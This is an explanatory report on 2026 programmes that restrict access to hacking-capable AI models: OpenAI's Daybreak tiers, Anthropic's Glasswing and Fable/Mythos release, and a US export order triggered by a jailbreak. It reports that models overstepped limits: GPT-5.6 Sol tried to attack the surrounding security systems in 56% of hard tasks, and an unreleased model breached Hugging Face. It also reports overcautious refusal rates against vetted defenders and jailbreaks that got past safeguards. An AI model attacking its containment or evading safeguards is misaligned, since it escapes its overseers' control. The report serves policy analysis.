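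OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a request for code to exploit a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For a user without approval, GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or refused and offered harmless alternatives, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For an approved user, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The next prompt asked for an attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 declined this even for the approved user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version available to fewer customers, built the attack tool and tested it on the practice server. Neither prompt contained any evidence that the user had permission, so OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the account.

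### From one check to two tiers

OpenAI had earlier planned to require a government ID from organisations that wanted to use certain future models, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours or days. Individuals who verified their identity faced fewer obstacles in security work, and a limited number of organisations got more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

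In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Anthropic had hand-picked the partners for its restricted model, Claude Mythos, in Project Glasswing. OpenAI instead planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, though at first it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted ones. In May it followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI expected this model to refuse less than GPT-5.5 but did not expect it to be much more capable.

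OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners approved by the US government, according to Open Magazine's *Uncle Sam Says No*. On 10 August OpenAI split its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks and exploit development, and it came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

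The tiers relax different safeguards. At launch, Blue removed the classifiers that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. Red gave users GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI compared them on requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue may still help a great deal with routine defensive work that the classifiers block by mistake.

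One of OpenAI's sample prompts asked for a tool to bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt the browser's cookies. Blue users got a refusal, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. An authorised tester could use such a tool to show a company what an intruder might steal, but a thief could use it to take over accounts, so preventing misuse at this tier depends heavily on whether OpenAI has approved the right people.

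### Access after the Critical rating

After rating GPT-6 Astra Critical, OpenAI planned to use Blue to extend access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities beyond the first small group of testers. Even the version with standard safeguards went to a limited set of Daybreak organisations before other paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

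OpenAI set out the following access rules in late November. "Reduced refusals" means that the user is blocked less often on security work, but safeguards still apply.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
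| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A person with Blue approval can therefore get extra help from GPT-6 Sol but generally not from Astra. OpenAI is working to change this. In November it was already letting more organisations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Blue, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

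GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has the tightest conditions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many exploits in a July study. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks.

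### An individual's application

A freelance researcher who wants Blue access to look for flaws in open-source software first needs an eligible paid plan and a setting called Advanced Account Security. The setting requires two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count as one. The key makes it much harder for someone who steals her password to use her access. The key requirement took effect on 1 September, according to the key maker Yubico (2026), but OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October.

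Applicants to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme verify their identity by submitting a photo of a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company (Willison, 2026). OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. It may also ask applicants what defensive work they plan to do, and it reviews each application before granting access.

If OpenAI approves an applicant, they agree to its Cyber Abuse Policy and may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Approval has no effect until they switch Daybreak on for a request. Even then, OpenAI can block a request that looks offensive or ambiguous, or pass it to a fallback model.

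Approved users can lose their approval by turning off the security setting or removing their only qualifying key. Fixing the problem does not restore their access. They must go through the identity check again, and OpenAI may turn them down. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed check or explain why it failed.

She cannot apply for Red. In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals, but Red is now only for businesses and a few individuals with exceptions.

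### A company's application

If a bank wants to test its own payment software, an administrator submits the application. OpenAI may ask about the bank's security expertise, its planned work and the account it will use. It may verify the bank as an organisation instead of checking each employee's identity. In May, OpenAI also let organisations skip the security setting for individuals if they confirmed that their own login systems resist phishing.

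The bank's administrator then chooses which employees and projects get access. OpenAI relies on the bank to vouch for its staff, and a dishonest tester at the bank may never have shown Persona an ID. The bank may use Daybreak only for internal work and cannot build it into a product for customers. The bank still needs OpenAI's approval if it buys access through Amazon's cloud.

To use GPT-6 Cyber, the bank needs further approval and must connect from approved internet addresses. Some customers have Zero Data Retention, which limits what OpenAI keeps of their traffic. They must also set up Private Safety Processing, presumably so that OpenAI can still check for misuse. OpenAI had warned in April that it might restrict permissive models where it could not see how customers used them.

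### What OpenAI leaves to its own judgment

OpenAI publishes its requirements on age, account security and authorised use. An applicant who meets them all can still be rejected, because OpenAI also considers "risk considerations", the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does not say how it measures any of these. The last factor seems likely to favour a large security company over an unknown researcher, although the researcher might find the more important flaw.

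This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's principles from April, when it promised to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use" by relying on "clear, objective criteria and methods". It gave identity verification as an example. An ID check can establish fairly objectively whether applicants are who they claim to be, but it reveals little about their intentions, so a criminal with a genuine passport and no record could pass.

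The check is still useful, because a person who has handed over a passport has more to lose by misusing the model and may find it harder to return after a ban. OpenAI acknowledges in *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its application page for companies, that the measures will not prevent all misuse.

### Wrongful refusals and lost access

Neither the exact number of approved users nor the share of applicants OpenAI rejects appears to be public. The April figures of thousands of people and hundreds of teams were for a planned expansion.

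In August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's own tests give this some support, since GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests even though it was meant for users OpenAI had already vetted for offensive testing. After security researchers complained, OpenAI trained that model's successor to refuse less. The 1.5% figure for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence of wrongful refusals, because OpenAI intended the model to refuse such work for most unvetted users.

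The clearest failure affected people OpenAI had already approved. Around 19 August, several users wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that their Blue access had disappeared without notice. OpenAI blamed a technical issue and emailed the affected users a link to verify again. The new check rejected some of them, and one could not restart it after three failed attempts. OpenAI later apologised and said it had removed the access in error while correcting a fault in its verification process.

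In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had worked with Blue for over a month described reapplying as instructed and being found ineligible. Support staff called the result final and could not restore the earlier approval. OpenAI may have had a sound reason for the second decision, but the user had no way to find out.

Another applicant, writing in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, had completed Persona's form, but OpenAI's system then recorded a failure. The applicant asked only for someone to check that the record matched Persona's result. Support staff repeatedly replied that they could not offer an appeal, another attempt or reasons. This handful of complaints comes from people who were refused, so it cannot show how often the system makes mistakes. Without appeals, however, OpenAI is also poorly placed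 to discover those mistakes.

Public evidence of misuse by approved users is thin. Outside testers have found ways past the safeguards on OpenAI's models.

Identity checks also don't stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest user. After its unreleased model breached Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and that Astra never did. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set, and it advises Daybreak customers to run such models in environments isolated from the open internet.

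### Privacy, independent researchers and applicants abroad

Applicants must trust Persona as well as OpenAI. According to The Blaze, researchers who found exposed Persona code claimed that the company's system screened selfies with facial recognition and would report suspicious activity to federal authorities. Dataconomy reports that Persona dismissed the investigation as "conspiracy theories" and said it strictly barred employees and investors from accessing raw customer data. Dataconomy also describes the reporting code as dormant, and the code's presence does not show that any OpenAI applicant's details reached the government.

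A simpler worry is how long the data is kept. In *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a user complained that under OpenAI's earlier check on organisations, Persona could keep face scans for up to three years and OpenAI could retrieve the IDs. A researcher who uses a pseudonym, perhaps because she investigates her own government's spyware, might reasonably refuse to take part.

Independent researchers also get less access than companies, although OpenAI wrote in April that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". One argument for the difference is that companies have contracts, administrators and a reputation to lose, and OpenAI can more easily confirm that a company owns the systems it wants to test. But much useful security research comes from people who test other organizations' software, and closing Red to individuals excludes careful researchers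 along with reckless ones.

This problem may be smaller in Anthropic's similar life sciences programme, because people who study dangerous pathogens mostly work in laboratories with some outside oversight.

OpenAI can turn down applicants because of the region they live in, without considering their work. It tells people in unsupported regions that it cannot approve them but that they can still use ChatGPT. A hospital technician in such a region could pay for Astra and still be unable to get the extra help with defending the hospital. OpenAI's help pages do not list the excluded regions or explain why they are excluded. The company holds that nationality alone should not decide access, but a fixed regional exclusion can have much the same effect on a person who lives there.

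OpenAI has also tried to widen access through funding. On 3 September it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and abroad (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The money could help a small water company that cannot afford the tools, if OpenAI approves the company.

Approved companies may come to depend on OpenAI's continued approval. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?*, written for European businesses, warns that a company's resilience starts to depend on an outside verification programme if its best defensive tool is available only through one. A company can reduce that risk by keeping a second supplier, but Google and Anthropic also vet the defenders who get their least restricted models.

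## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI opened its programme to applicants, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skills. Its approach was much narrower than OpenAI's: it gave the model only to organisations it had picked. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and said it did not plan to release the preview to the public.

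### What the tests found

In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three that developers had since fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

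*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's security research site, explains that Mythos Preview could turn the flaws it found into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete one. The paper calls this ability one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model before Mythos, at exploiting flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs code from websites. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. On the same test, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits and got partway to an exploit in 29 more cases. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws in version 148, so the result was mainly a concern for people who had not yet updated. A real attacker would usually have to get past other defences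 in the browser too.

Another test used about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded each crash from one (the mildest) to five (the attacker controls what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched targets, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

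Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview at its own discretion. Its safety framework did not require this. In the system card, its report on the model's tests, Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose thresholds do not cover cyberattacks. The company judged the catastrophic risks that the policy does cover to be low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

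In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compares Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had a much better reason to withhold its model, because it had specific evidence that the model could attack software used around the world, while OpenAI acted on a general worry about a technology it did not yet understand.

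### How Anthropic chose its partners

The eleven launch partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and four others: Cisco, Apple, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. Most of them make or maintain software, chips or network equipment that many other organisations depend on. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, which brought the first phase to roughly 50. They could scan their own code and open-source code, but only for defensive purposes, and Anthropic's usage policy still applied.

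Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access to the preview, but its announcement gave other companies no similar way to apply.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group covered industries with little presence in the first phase, such as power, water and healthcare. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

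Anthropic chose partners for whom a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion concerns how many people depend on the code, not the size of the organisation. A ten-person non-profit could meet it by maintaining a small program that runs on a billion phones. A hospital group whose software serves only its own two million patients would fall far short, although an attack on it could kill people.

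The figure described most partners, so it was probably a guide and not a strict minimum. Anthropic made the estimates itself, and its announcement did not give them for individual partners, which makes it hard for an excluded organisation to argue that it belonged on the list. The company seems to have seen a problem with keeping this role, since it suggested in April that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be a better place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

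### The White House objection

Anthropic had first tried to expand the programme in late April. It wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and an administration official spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about it.

One of the government's reasons was security, because each new user adds another chance of misuse. There was already some evidence for this concern, since a small group in a private online forum gained access to the preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme. The Next Web calls the details unclear and does not report that the group attacked anyone. The incident shows that Anthropic could choose its partners carefully and still fail to keep other people out. But it happened before any expansion, so it supports tighter security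 for every account at least as much as it supports a shorter list of partners.

The other reason was computing capacity. Anthropic runs Mythos on a limited supply of chips, and officials feared that use by 120 organisations would slow the government's own use of the model. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, was among the officials who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Axios reported the company's reply that "compute is not a constraint", but outsiders had no way to check who was right.

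Better vetting might address the security concern, and Anthropic could have addressed the capacity concern by reserving some computing power for the government. The capacity concern also has little to do with safety. If officials wanted a water company to wait so that the National Security Agency (NSA) could get faster answers, they were acting as a customer who wanted priority. The NSA was one of the agencies using Mythos, and it is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

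The objection appears to have had no legal force, so Anthropic could probably have signed up the 70 companies anyway. News reports mentioned no statute, order or contract that let the White House veto Anthropic's choice of customers. On 5 May the administration was still considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

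Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate, though. It was fighting the Pentagon in court, and the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies use its models despite the designation. About five weeks after the objection, Anthropic admitted roughly 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had first proposed. It said it had worked closely with the government in the meantime, but it did not say whether officials had changed their minds or, if so, why.

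### Fable for the public and Mythos for approved users

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later, it released such a model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient less than three months earlier.

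Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5 by offering a single model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use. When a request touches on certain dangerous topics, such as hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic first offered it through Glasswing to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

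Suppose a web developer asks Fable 5 to redesign a payment page and then to write an exploit for a flaw in it. Fable would do the redesign, but Opus 4.8 would probably answer the exploit request. A Glasswing partner could send both requests to Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but security researchers would presumably encounter them far more often than other users.

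This design may explain how Anthropic moved so quickly. On 2 June it had said the main difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. With Fable 5 it accepted less precise safeguards, set cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests, and kept the less restricted version for people it had vetted.

The arrangement has a weakness that the April release did not. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards can reach abilities that Anthropic meant only for approved users. A government order interrupted access to both models in June, but they were back by 1 July (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

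Anthropic kept the division in later versions but changed how organisations could get Mythos. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access. Anthropic had at first invited most of its partners, but it now had an application process more like OpenAI's.

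Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is also about two-thirds cheaper than the preview. Anthropic charges for the tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model reads and writes. A security scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would have cost $3,750 at the preview's listed price but costs $1,200 with Mythos 5.2. Even the earlier price would not have deterred many companies, so being left off the list was probably the greater obstacle.

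### The pause on general release

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed some launches. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage.

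In the same essay, Amodei announced other delays that are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists these steps separately from the paused launches, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the training delay as a pause in release.

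The training delay and the release pause affect customers differently. The delay applies to a model that does not exist yet, and Anthropic will review the delay in January. The pause holds back new models that Anthropic would otherwise have launched, and it lasts until the classifiers improve. Anthropic could start training in January and still keep its new models from the public.

The pause applies to new models, so the public can presumably keep using Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks before the essay. The pause also covers only general release, so Anthropic could offer a stronger model to approved organisations in the meantime, which would put them ahead of the public, as they were in April.

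Anthropic has also become more cautious about how its own staff use its models. Before giving them wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview in February, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. According to Amodei, it has since limited internal use of a newer frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

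Amodei described the delays as costly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, so investors were not alarmed, at least at first.

### The head start and the organisations left out

The best argument for Glasswing is that its benefits reach people who never use Mythos. If a partner fixes a flaw in Linux or a web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including companies that Anthropic turned away. The makers of widely used software also have the most to fix, so giving them the model first made sense. A public release would have given attackers the model on the same day.

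The length of the head start is less certain. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. But Axios had reported on 5 May, four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. OpenAI also restricted its model's hacking abilities, so defenders did not immediately lose their whole advantage, but being on Anthropic's list was no longer the only way to get such abilities.

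Defenders also benefit only if they fix the flaws they find. Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slow part, so many of the 10,000 flaws may still have been unfixed. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview built exploits for flaws that the browser's developers had already fixed. As attackers get similar models, a small clinic that takes months to install updates could be in more danger after a fix is published than before.

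Some partners also gained a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and they could learn to work with Mythos while smaller competitors had to rely on weaker models. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. A start-up selling software for finding flaws could use Fable from June, but without the abilities that mattered most to its business. Unless it got into Glasswing or an early version of the verification programme, it may have had to wait until October for those, six months after its largest rivals got the preview.

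This advantage was hard to avoid in the first few weeks, when Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted and had to give some users access first. It became harder to justify as the months passed. Anthropic itself expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion.

Organisations outside the United States had even less access at first. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. An Indian bank or a German power company could install the partners' fixes to shared software, but it could use Mythos to check its own code only if it was among the 40 or so other members. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but Anthropic's announcement did not name them, so it is unclear how many organisations in India or the European Union gained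 access. Anthropic already supplied its models in Europe through an Irish subsidiary, so European firms outside the programme lacked access because Anthropic had not selected them, not because it couldn't sell to them.

The 100-million-person estimate also affects countries differently. India has more than 1.4 billion people, so a single national payment system there could easily qualify. No EU member has 100 million people, so the operator of a national power grid in Germany or France would not qualify if an attack affected only its own country, even if the whole country lost power.

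Foreign governments also had less influence than the US over who got access next. In April, US officials could press Anthropic to protect their own share of its computing power, with the Pentagon dispute as leverage. Indian and European officials could ask for access too, but they had much less to bargain with.

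## The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it worldwide three days later. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut out everyone until the government relented. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

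### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private companies. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and runs Claude in its own cloud. Its researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for its opinion of the model.

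Officials called Anthropic on Friday. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that the officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and had not previously mentioned any national-security threat. Amodei argued in several calls that the weakness was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and late that evening it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

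### How a private letter became a worldwide restriction

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations. Most of its restrictions are public, but BIS can send a company an "is-informed letter", a private notice that the company needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

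Commerce has mostly used these letters for computer chips and the machines that make them. It might tell an American manufacturer that it needs a licence to ship equipment to a particular Chinese factory. Such letters often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Lutnick's letter was far broader. He required a licence to supply the two models to "any destination worldwide" or any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

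The restriction on people inside the United States relied on the "deemed export" rule. The regulation, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, applies to anyone who releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled technical drawings to a visiting Chinese engineer, the law treats this as sending the drawings to China.

Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", but export law defines "foreign person" more narrowly. BIS's guidance *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a group that includes many refugees.

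The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess its legal basis. Reporters then obtained copies, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

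Beyond those two grounds, the government's reasoning must still largely be inferred. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts. He also did not explain why letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it, so lawyers have had to reconstruct the probable argument from the regulations. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him for the evidence, the standard he had applied and the conditions for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

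### A team of ten with three foreign nationals

Suppose ten programmers in Chicago use Fable 5. Seven are US citizens, two are a Canadian and an Indian on work visas, and one is a Brazilian with a green card. The Brazilian is a permanent resident, so she is not a "foreign person". Anthropic would have needed a licence only for the Canadian and the Indian, and could lawfully have kept serving the other eight.

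But Anthropic had no quick way to find this out. Its sign-up process did not ask for nationality, and users can easily disguise their location, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Even an accurate location would not have helped, because all ten programmers work in Chicago. They might also reach Fable through a coding tool that sends everyone's requests from one company account. Anthropic would then see one American customer and could not separate the Canadian's requests from her colleagues'. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the restrictions could extend to such indirect use.

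Anthropic could have asked the employer, which probably knows its workers' immigration status, to block the two programmers and certify that it had done so. With a few weeks' notice, that might have worked for large customers. But Lutnick gave Anthropic no time to arrange it. The order took effect on a Friday evening, and Anthropic had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people. If it had left the Chicago account open, each request from the Canadian or the Indian could have counted as an unlicensed export. The only safe choice was to close that account and almost every other one, even though Lutnick had never told Anthropic to cut off Americans.

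The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls on the model could keep it from some of the researchers needed to fix it.

On 26 June Lutnick avoided the nationality problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. He let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. If the Chicago firm had been on the list, all ten programmers could have used Mythos 5.

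Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable stayed under restriction. This makes sense if the main concern was who would use the model. Anthropic had also limited Mythos to selected partners when it released the model in April, but it had chosen them itself. Now Lutnick approved the partners, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

### What Anthropic changed

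Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. The company trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported. The classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affects programmers like the team in Chicago.

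The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick acted. But safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap worth closing.

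Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
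- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

On this scale, a jailbreak that only gets a new model to do what older models already do would score low on the first criterion, even if anyone could use it.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In his letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

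### Whether the weakness justified the order

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials claimed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

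Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws Fable had found minor and previously known, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

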